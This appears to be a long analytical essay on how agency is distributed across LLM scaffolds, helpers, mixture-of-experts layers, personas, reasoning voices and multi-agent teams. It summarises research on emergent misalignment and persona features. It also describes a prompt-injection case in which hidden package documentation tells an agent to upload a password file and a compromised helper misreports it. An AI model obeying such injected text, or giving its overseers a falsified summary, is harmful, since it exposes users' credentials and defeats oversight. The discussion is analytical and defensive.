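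Herd set out the idea in April 2023, when the best-known example was AutoGPT, a program that called GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue a goal the user had typed in. He compared the model alone to a person who produces excellent language automatically but has no executive function or episodic memory. Executive function is the brain's ability to direct its own thinking, such as by choosing a subgoal, judging whether it has been met and noticing when the same steps are being repeated without progress. A chatbot's user does this by deciding what to ask next and whether the answer is good enough. In AutoGPT, a script did it by sending the model further prompts.

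Episodic memory is the recall of particular past experiences. AutoGPT approximated it by saving text from earlier steps and retrieving passages that resembled the current one. Herd expected memory and executive function to make each other more useful. If an agent failed to order a hairbrush online, it could first use an executive step to work out what went wrong. If the order form was the problem, it should recall orders from similar websites, but if it never found a hairbrush, it should recall times when a shop called hairbrushes something else. Memory would help executive function by bringing long-term goals back into the prompt, which would make the agent less likely to get distracted. Improving any one part would therefore improve what the others could do.

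He admitted that AutoGPT had accomplished little that was useful and often got stuck in loops. He also acknowledged that continued development of large models might overtake the approach.

### What has moved into the model

Claude Code has most of the parts that Herd described. Anthropic's *Glossary* defines Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it, but the model now makes many decisions that scripts used to make.

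Engineers at Anthropic treat each piece of a scaffold as an assumption about what the model can't do by itself, and they test these assumptions by removing pieces. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to end its work too early as its context window filled, so the engineers cleared the window partway through a job and gave written notes to a fresh agent. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this tendency, which made the resets "dead weight".

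In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a larger scaffold for building whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator used the running program and reported faults. From a one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games, the planner produced 16 features spread over ten rounds of work. The full system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent given the same request, but its games could be played, while the single agent's didn't respond to the controls. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the division into rounds because the model could keep a long build coherent without it. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started too soon and built fewer features. The evaluator remained worth its cost only for work near the limit of what the model could do reliably.

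Models have also become better at deciding what to remember. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models that kept notes in a folder while playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two that were nearly identical, and had got no further than the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its failures, and had won three gym badges. Anthropic also let Opus 4.6 write code to filter its tools' results before reading them, so that the model rather than the scaffold chose what it read. This raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 45.3% to 61.6%.

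Checking has moved in the same direction. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describing how Claude Fable 5 debugged a program by taking measurements, adding logs and confirming that the fix worked before declaring success. According to Cherny, nothing in Claude Code's instructions told it to do this.

Some functions have to stay outside the model. A model can learn when to save a note, but something else has to store the file. Anthropic also expects scaffolds to keep enforcing limits, such as by asking the user to confirm an action that would be hard to reverse. So Herd seems to have been right about which functions an agent needs, but less right about how many would remain separate components. Herd still describes current language models as having no episodic memory and very little executive function. The first point is fair for a model without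 its files, but the second looks out of date. Nobody can tell from the scaffold's code whether planning is now a distinct part inside the trained network.

### The case for a separate coordination layer

Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, thinks this migration into the model can't be complete. Chang (2026) makes the argument in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, having first circulated it in December 2025. He describes a language model as a vast store of patterns that responds quickly and automatically, like what psychologists call System 1 thinking. He argues that AGI would also need System 2, which is slow, deliberate thinking, and he expects it to come from a layer built above the model.

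The layer would have four levels. The lowest brings up the patterns that suit the task. The second checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. The third keeps a lasting record of commitments and the reasons for them, so that the system can revise a conclusion without starting again. The top level coordinates several models and decides when to assert an answer, revise it or decline to give one.

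Chang gives a formula for the lowest level. The strength with which a prompt binds the model to a pattern is

*S* = *ρ* − *d* − *γ* log *k*

where *ρ* is how strongly the prompt supports the pattern, *d* is how much the model's output shifts under small disturbances, *k* is the number of examples or other cues in the prompt, and *γ* sets the cost of adding more. The model follows whichever pattern has the highest *S*, which may be a rule in the prompt or a habit from training. In one experiment, Chang showed models two sums in which the minus sign meant plus: 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7. Every frontier model he tested then answered 11 to 8 − 3. The formula also implies that extra examples eventually do harm, because the support levels off while the cost keeps growing.

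The experiment shows that much depends on what goes into the prompt, but not that something other than the model has to choose it. Models now write many of their own plans and notes. Chang replies that training a model to reason only makes it better at imitating deliberation, including inventing fluent justifications for wrong answers. He reports that sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong, rose with capability across the GPT-5 line and reached 11.4% in GPT-5.1. But further training may still fix this fault, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5.1.

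Anthropic's application builder is better evidence for Chang's view that language models need a coordination layer. Agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, and the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of itself. However, the evaluator was still a language model, which Chang considers insufficient. The improvement came from giving it different instructions and keeping it apart from the work it was judging. A coordination layer may therefore be necessary without being a new kind of mechanism.

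### Keeping the model and swapping the scaffold

Researchers can measure how much an agent's performance depends on its scaffold by running the same model in several scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) did this with five models on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. One scaffold was a simple loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and a third had the model write a full plan before it could use any tools. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted each question three times.

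For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, leaving out attempts affected by a software defect. Counting those attempts as failures reduced the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points on the same questions. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to their scaffolds. Two important limitations are that Starace ran the models with their reasoning mode off, which may have made an explicit plan more valuable than usual, and that the simple loop had a web browser while the others had a search tool.

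The gaps are even larger in other comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for software engineering, and 34% with a generalist scaffold.

Yet the scaffold had little effect on success in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. One scaffold gave the model only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing, with no time limit. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens (the small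 units of text that models process) used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. *BankerToolBench* (2026) also found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time in investment banking tasks.

The studies that found little difference in accuracy compared widely used general-purpose scaffolds. A scaffold plausibly matters a great deal when it lacks something the task requires, and otherwise mainly affects cost. Better models might also depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on a coding benchmark ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But this comparison combines two versions of Opus and includes fewer scaffolds for Opus than for Sonnet, and Starace's results suggest the opposite.

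One cannot simply add the scaffold's contribution to the model's. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a scaffold that helps one model may hinder another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models ranked under different scaffolds, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. The score was 0.85 on one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, but only 0.15 on another, OnlineMind2Web. On tasks like those in OnlineMind2Web, it makes little sense to ask which model is best without naming the scaffold.

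### Which parts are worth treating as agents?

None of this shows that a component has goals. Dennett's test is whether ascribing goals to it lets us predict something that we couldn't predict from its design, and memory clearly fails this test. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of notes, whichever comes first, so the model won't see a note on line 300 unless it opens the file. We can predict this from the loading rule, and assuming that the memory has goals doesn't improve the prediction.

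Most tools fail it too. In Anthropic's hosted agents, the scaffold sends a tool a name and an input and receives a string of text. The interface is the same whether the string comes from a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator. But a tool call can also start another agent, as in Claude Code, so the connection between two parts doesn't reveal whether the part at the other end is an agent.

Checking steps vary more. A test suite is an ordinary program, but Claude Code can also use a separate model to review proposed actions and block risky ones. This reviewer isn't given the results of earlier tool calls, so hostile text on a web page can't influence it directly. Knowing what information it receives and which actions it blocks probably predicts its behaviour better than assuming it has a general desire to prevent harm.

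The evaluator in Anthropic's application builder is a closer case. It had a browser and explicit instructions, and in one round of work it had 27 criteria to test. If its goal was to find faults, we would expect it to reject work in which it found serious ones. In early runs, it identified real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. A known tendency to be generous towards text written by language models predicted this better than the assigned goal did, as Herd would expect. After several revisions to its instructions, it filed specific bugs wherever the work departed from the agreed plan, and the assigned goal became a better predictor of its behaviour.

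The model is harder to separate from the whole because it makes nearly every decision. Its habits seem to persist from one scaffold to another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Inkling spent 42–51% of its time reading and searching across the scaffolds it ran in, while GLM-5.3 spent 30–58% testing, building and checking code. Ascribing a goal to the model helps to explain Fable 5's careful debugging, which its instructions didn't call for. Doing the same for Sonnet 4.5 would have been misleading, because it sometimes stopped early, which an agent that simply wanted to finish the job wouldn't do, and the length of the prompt predicted this behaviour better.

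A delegated helper is the hardest part to fit into Herd's description. According to Anthropic's documentation, a helper in Claude Code has its own context window, instructions, tools and permissions, and it can run on a different model. It works through its own loop, returns a summary, and can start helpers of its own, up to a fixed depth. Since it is made of the same kinds of parts as the main agent, if ascribing goals to the main agent is useful, ascribing them to the helper probably is too.

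One also has to keep track of what the helper believes. Claude Code's built-in planning helper starts without the user's file of project instructions. Suppose the file forbids adding outside software libraries. The main agent has read this but the helper hasn't, so the helper may recommend adding one. Someone who treated the two as one agent with one set of beliefs wouldn't predict this.

The missing file is a fact about design, as Herd could point out, but the prediction follows from it only if we also assume that the helper is trying to produce a good plan from what it knows. Herd could add that the helper's goal is only borrowed, because the main agent wrote it and the helper stops once it has reported. That limits how far the helper's goals can depart from those of the whole system, but they may still help predict what the helper will do before it reports.

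The main agent need not be the most capable one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a setup where the cheaper Sonnet 5 does the work and consults Fable 5 about once per task. According to Anthropic, this achieves about 92% of Fable 5's performance on a coding benchmark at 63% of the cost. Herd asked whether the key question was the alignment of whatever is at the top. In this setup the weaker model is in charge, and it may depend on advice it couldn't have worked out itself.

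### Where the goals come from

Herd lists seven sources from which a language model agent can acquire goals, and most of them aren't agents. He doesn't assume that the whole agent has one simple goal. The examples below apply his list to the online shop.

| Source of the goal | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training to predict human writing | Model | Finishing a repair as a conscientious programmer would |
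| Later training that rewards certain answers | Model | Getting tests to pass, whether or not the program is right |
| The developer's instructions | Scaffold | Adding a line to each saved change that credits Claude |
| The user's request | Prompt | Fixing the failing tests |
| Prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in other material | Tool result | Sending the shop's passwords to a stranger |
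| The model's own reasoning | Loop | Repairing the receipt before anything else |
| Learning that changes how the system interprets a goal | Memory | Counting a repair as finished only when every test passes |

The credit line is a real case. Anthropic tells users that if Claude follows a rule they didn't write, the scaffold may have added it. The sources of goals also interact. Herd accepts that no goal comes from reasoning alone, because reasoning draws on what the model learned in training.

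Suppose the shop's agent reads the documentation of a package it has downloaded, and somebody has hidden an instruction there for AI agents to upload the shop's password file before running any tests. The file-reading tool returns the instruction with the rest of the text, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt. The prompt now contains the developer's request and an attacker's, and both are only text. Claude Code has several defences, including a program that scans tool results for suspicious content. If the model still outputs a request to upload the file, the reviewer judges that action without having seen the documentation, so the hidden instruction can't affect its decision. Anthropic's hosted agents also keep access credentials where code the model writes can't reach them.

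The goal the system ends up pursuing depends on the model's training, the scan, the reviewer and where the passwords are stored. If the attack succeeded, anyone who knew only that the system was trying to fix the tests would be wrong about what it did next. They would need to know about the parts, but they could predict the outcome fairly well without treating the documentation or the scanner as an agent, so Herd's description works here.

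It works less well if a helper reads the documentation, because the main agent sees only the helper's summary. A helper that has taken up the attacker's goal could leave out the hidden sentence and report that the package needs the password file uploaded before its tests will run. An engineer could anticipate a summary like that only by considering what the helper was trying to achieve.

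## Is a single trained model already made of parts?

An agent and its helper can run on the same model and still have different goals, because they have different instructions. The "smaller AIs" that Kulveit suggests, for helpfulness and harmlessness, would instead exist inside the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He imagines these parts interacting in ways that change the whole AI over time, perhaps as it prepares data for its own further training. He leaves open whether a part "cares" about its objective or only "predicts" what would serve it.

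Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller would be dangerous for a toddler, and it gives the dose and the number of a poison helpline. Two parts with different objectives could have produced this answer, or a single process that has learned how a sensible pharmacist replies. The answer is the same either way, so to tell which one did, researchers have to look inside the network or see how the network changes with further training.

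### Experts without a subject

Designers deliberately divide mixture-of-experts models into parts. A language model passes each token through many layers. In an ordinary model, every token that reaches a layer goes through the same feed-forward network, a block of calculations that transforms it. A mixture-of-experts layer typically has between 8 and 128 of these blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them.

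The router multiplies the token's current representation, *x*, by a matrix of weights, which gives each expert *i* a score *h*ᵢ. It then converts the scores into proportions:

*g*ᵢ = exp(*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*h*ⱼ)

If a router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their proportions are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If it picks the top two, the result is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's, and the other two experts are not run. The next layer has its own experts and its own router, which chooses again. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that such models can use as little as 2–15% of their weights on each input, so developers can make them much larger without a matching rise in running costs.

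Despite their name, the experts in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B do not each specialise in one subject, such as medicine or law. Lasy and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes a model's internal state as a few active features from a long list, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and assigned each one to one of about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 features should fall into one group. They fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, compared with about 16.6 for random sorting, so an expert's features are only somewhat related.

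This has two plausible explanations. Two unrelated features rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Developers also usually penalise the router for relying on a few experts. When a batch of training text is mostly about one subject, the router can avoid the penalty only by spreading that subject across all the experts.

Experts do specialise in other ways. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts in the deepest layers perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, whatever the text is about. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) showed in five models that tokens with similar internal representations go to similar experts. They acknowledge that texts from different fields often use very different experts, but the patterns were hard to interpret. When different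 models answered the same maths question, their choices of expert overlapped by about 60%, no more than when they answered different questions.

This divides the model's computation, not its goals. An expert transforms one token at a time and keeps nothing for the next one. Training adjusts the experts and the routers together to improve the same final output, so no expert has a separate objective that could conflict with the others. We can predict what an expert will do from the router's scores and the expert's weights, and supposing that it wants to close brackets doesn't improve the prediction. Harmlessness might still depend on some experts more than others, but we shouldn't expect the boundaries between objectives to match the ones the designers drew between experts.

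### Mixing different kinds of block

The blocks in a network can also be of different types. In 2023, Roman Leventov argued that AGI could come from combining about five types of neural network block, a few dozen classical algorithms to direct them, and a dozen or two tools, such as a physics simulator and a theorem prover.

Leventov's argument rests on a trade-off between two ways of using earlier text. The attention layers in a Transformer, the standard design for language models, compare each token with those before it. They can recover an exact detail from far back, but the computation they need grows quickly with the length of the text. A state-space layer, such as Mamba, instead carries forward a running summary of fixed size, which needs less computation but can lose details. Neither is best at everything, and early hybrids had already outperformed models built from one type alone.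 Leventov thought a mixed design would come within a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency. Developers would then have little reason to abandon blocks they had already learned to optimise and study, so he expected the Transformer to last at least until the first AGI. He disagreed with people who expected a new design to replace the old ones.

Hybrids have since become ordinary products. AI21 Labs released Jamba in March 2024 with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids of October 2025 use nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Leventov was right that the two types would combine and that attention would survive, but these models mix only two ways of handling long text, a narrower range of blocks than he predicted. As with experts, developers train the blocks together as one network, so the added variety doesn't give a hybrid more parts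 that could count as agents.

### Narrow training that changes the whole model

If a single trained model has parts with their own objectives, nobody designed them. The best evidence about such parts comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

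*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model therefore wasn't just learning to write bad code. If coding and ethics were separate modules, training on code should not have changed the model's other answers.

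In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect in many other fields. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then tested the copies with 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour. Wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while correct ones did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked for ten quick ways to make money. The ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelance work first, while the copy trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.

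The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active and tested each one by steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to the model's internal state as it runs, or subtracting it. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies reduced them. Further training on only 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code.

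### One bad character or several?

A single feature is active in every misaligned model, which suggests that they share one villainous persona. Misaligned models may also share attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Of the five heads that did most to push each copy towards misalignment, three were the same in all the copies. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. This test used only nine prompts, but replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

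The shared structure also seems to exist before the bad training begins. Nadaf had a larger Qwen model read identical responses twice, first with the speaker described as reckless and then as cautious. The difference in its internal state gave a small set of directions representing who was speaking, which were similar across four unrelated fields. Removing these directions from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while adding them to the untouched model raised broad misalignment to as much as 45.4%. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment didn't isolate a part responsible only for the broad effect.

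Other results are hard to explain with a single villainous persona. Most of the ten features that best controlled misalignment in GPT-4o related to sarcasm or fiction, and different training sets activated different combinations of them. Copies trained on obviously wrong advice were more likely to give absurd or satirical answers, while copies trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control.

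Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split between how some models behave and how they describe themselves. They fine-tuned a Qwen model in six ways, then asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet the version trained on bad security advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 97% of questions, and the version trained on bad legal advice did so for 92%. A preliminary analysis of the models' internals suggested that they encode harmful behaviour and self-description almost independently.

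The evidence fits a shared stock of traits better than a single villain or a fixed set of villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features in four open models to web text about villains and domination, which suggests that the traits come from such text. Training may also suppress good traits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features became less active in misaligned models, and that restoring them made the models better behaved. Harmful training can also make the characters a model plays less distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes models that, after such training, gave more extreme and less consistent answers to questionnaires they filled in as characters.

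Traits such as sarcasm and a tendency to deceive aren't agents, because they don't need beliefs or plans of their own. They are dispositions of the sort Herd expects components to have. A whole character is a better candidate for an agent. Someone who knew only that a model had learned to give bad car advice would expect more of it, but by imagining the sort of person who gives such advice, they might have foreseen the bank robbery. The intentional stance therefore improves the prediction, but it treats the whole model as a malicious character, so the improvement is no reason to think that a malicious part was competing with a kind one.

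### Many characters, one Assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, turns this way of thinking into a general account. A language model first learns to predict text of all kinds. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to track what each of them knows and wants, so it learns to simulate many characters. Developers then train it on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". On this account, the later training mostly selects and refines one character, and a user is in effect talking to that character.

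On this account, emergent misalignment happens because training makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would have written the training examples. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is probably malicious or joking, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that kind of person. If the user's prompt asks for insecure code, writing it shows only that the Assistant follows instructions, and models trained on examples with such prompts don't become broadly misaligned.

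The persona selection model implies that a network can produce many characters but that nearly all ordinary conversations involve one, whereas Kulveit describes parts that operate at the same time. Helpfulness and harmlessness would then be two traits of the Assistant, and they could conflict as a person's traits do. Marks and colleagues describe a small conflict of this kind. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer by calling the sum incorrect, then corrected itself. They suspect that the model predicts both that the Assistant will say no to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks, and that it will be knowledgeable. These two incompatible tendencies can explain the contradictory answer without two agents.

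A model might also have goals that belong to none of the characters it plays. Suppose it can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies. Or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would honestly say he doesn't know. The system would then deceive the user even though neither character lied. The mechanism that selects the character could be very simple, but one would have to know about it to predict what the system would do.

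Marks and colleagues discuss this possibility as one point on a spectrum. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent, often called a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. One experiment counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would give the Assistant a harmless probability problem, and on tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its Assistant training, the same network typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds across many variants of the experiment.

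Preferences associated with the Assistant therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The network itself might have acquired the preferences, or the Assistant's traits might have leaked into other characters. In either case, the characters aren't isolated from one another as separately built agents would be. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they allow that much more of the later kind of training could create goals that don't belong to any character.

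### Voices in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, so several characters could appear in a single response. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models of various sizes. They used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation in the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same origins, to ask a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective, after adjusting for the length of the text.

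The AI judge also estimated how many voices were present, described their personalities and assigned each word to one of them. In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge found seven voices, including one that proposed livelier wording and another that objected when a proposal added an idea that wasn't in the original. It found a single voice in DeepSeek-V3's attempt.

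To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned words to the right person 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the judge can count speakers when there really are several, but not that it would count only one when a single person argues with themselves on paper. A test of that second case would be the most useful comparison for a model's reasoning.

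The conversational style seems to help. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found a feature for expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They tested its effect on number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and made the model check its results and abandon failed attempts more often. Steering it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

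In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more. By step 120, the judge identified two characters who referred to themselves as "we", one methodical and the other inclined to use trial and error.

Kim and colleagues take no side on whether such reasoning is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion. Their measurements also don't settle whether the voices are agents in Dennett's sense. In the rewriting task, an agent that wanted to preserve the original meaning should keep objecting to unfaithful wording, even after other voices had persuaded the model to accept it for a long stretch. If the model has merely learned to follow each proposal with a check, a sentence's position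 in the sequence should predict objections just as well as that goal does. Kim and colleagues didn't compare these predictions. The steering result makes the simpler explanation more attractive, because strengthening one feature increased questioning, disagreement and checking together.

Even if the voices prove stable, they may not have different goals. The methodical character and the experimenter in the puzzle model were both trying to reach the target number, but they went about it differently. Herd already expects such differences in tendency between components.

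## When do several AI systems do better than one?

A team can outperform all of its members if they are good at different things. Imas and colleagues built this idea into an economic model in October 2026, to study how AI might change the size and make-up of firms. Their example uses two skills. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The model scores a team by the harmonic mean of its average skills:

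*L* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

where *a* is the members' average coding skill and *b* is their average writing skill. The coder alone scores 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does the writer. As a pair they average 5 at both skills, so they score 5. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, which suits work that one weak part can spoil, such as a good program with a manual nobody can follow.

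Suppose an AI model has a skill of 4 at both tasks and so scores 4. It beats the coder and the writer when each works alone, but loses to the two of them together. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of combined skills "mosaic intelligence", and testing one worker at a time does not reveal it. But if the model improves to 6 at both tasks, it beats the pair, even though each of them is still better than the model at their own specialty.

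### How large should a team be?

In a larger team, people can divide the work more finely, but each of them has more colleagues to keep up with. The model gives the output per worker in a team of *m* as

*L* × exp(*φm*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)ᶜ⁻¹

where *φ* sets how much the team gains from dividing the work, and *c* is coordination, the members' average ability to work with others. The middle term rises quickly and then levels off. If *c* is below 1, the last term keeps falling as the team grows. Output per worker peaks when the two effects balance, at a team size of

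*φ*/(1 − *c*) − 1

With *φ* at 1.75 and coordination (*c*) at 0.75, the best team size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Better coordination raises this number, while better coding or writing doesn't change it. Small improvements in coordination matter more as *c* approaches 1. The best size is 34 when *c* is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the team grows.

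Human teams stay below that point because attention is limited, explanations lose detail and people have interests of their own. Copies of an AI model have the same weights and could share their complete working notes, so they might eventually get past it. Imas and colleagues consider this an open empirical question. They acknowledge that their formula is a little ad hoc, so the numbers illustrate how the forces interact but are not estimates of how large a real team should be.

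Coordination can make a weak worker valuable. Someone with a skill of only 1 at both tasks but coordination of 0.97 would produce about 2.4 units alone, less than anyone else. Adding this person to a team of three coders and three writers would raise the team's output from about 83 to 91.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* also found that a team depends heavily on its coordinator. In this 2026 study, an orchestrator directed a few specialised subagents, all running on small models. On tasks that relied on tools, such teams could beat much larger single models with direct access to them. The orchestrator's capacity mattered more than the subagents', and letting the subagents reason at length helped little or did harm. The orchestrator needed to be capable itself, unlike the coordinator in the economic model.

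### Why copies gain less

Two copies of the coder still average 9 and 1, so they score 1.8, the same as one. Copies can gain from dividing the work. In the model, six coders produce 5.0 units each, compared with 3.6 for a coder working alone. But a team of three coders and three writers produces 13.8 units each, mostly because its members make up for each other's weaknesses. Copies of one AI system can't do this because they all have the same weaknesses.

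Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Team of Thoughts* that most AI teams consist of copies of the same model. They propose testing which model coordinates best, then making it an orchestrator that calls on several different models as if they were tools.

Copies can still make different mistakes if they have different information. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how Cursor, which makes coding software, tried three kinds of reviewer. One received the full record of an agent's work, another saw only the output, and a third saw only the codebase. None caught everything, but together they were more reliable. Copies can also take on different roles. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act and gradually specialise. Such differences help a team notice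 oversights and organise its work, but if the underlying model can't do a certain kind of reasoning, another copy probably can't either.

Cursor also gave teams of agents the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and told them to write a new version without access to the original code. Planners divided the job into tasks and workers carried them out. Some teams used one model for both roles, while others paired a powerful planner with cheaper workers. Every team passed all the tests in a suite of millions of queries, so mixing models didn't affect success, but it let cheaper models do most of the coding. Conflicting edits had bogged down Cursor's previous system, so how the agents coordinated seems to have mattered more than whether they ran on different models.

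### One agent against five teams

Teams usually do more computation than a single agent, which makes many comparisons unfair. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave one agent and five kinds of team the same maximum number of tokens for reasoning before the answer. The questions required several facts in turn, as in "Which river runs through the town where this film's director was born?" The experiment used four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families, and every team consisted of copies of one model.

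In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and each worker passed its result to the next. In the subtask team, workers solved separate parts at the same time. The role team sent the whole question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate team, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge chose the best answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

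| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

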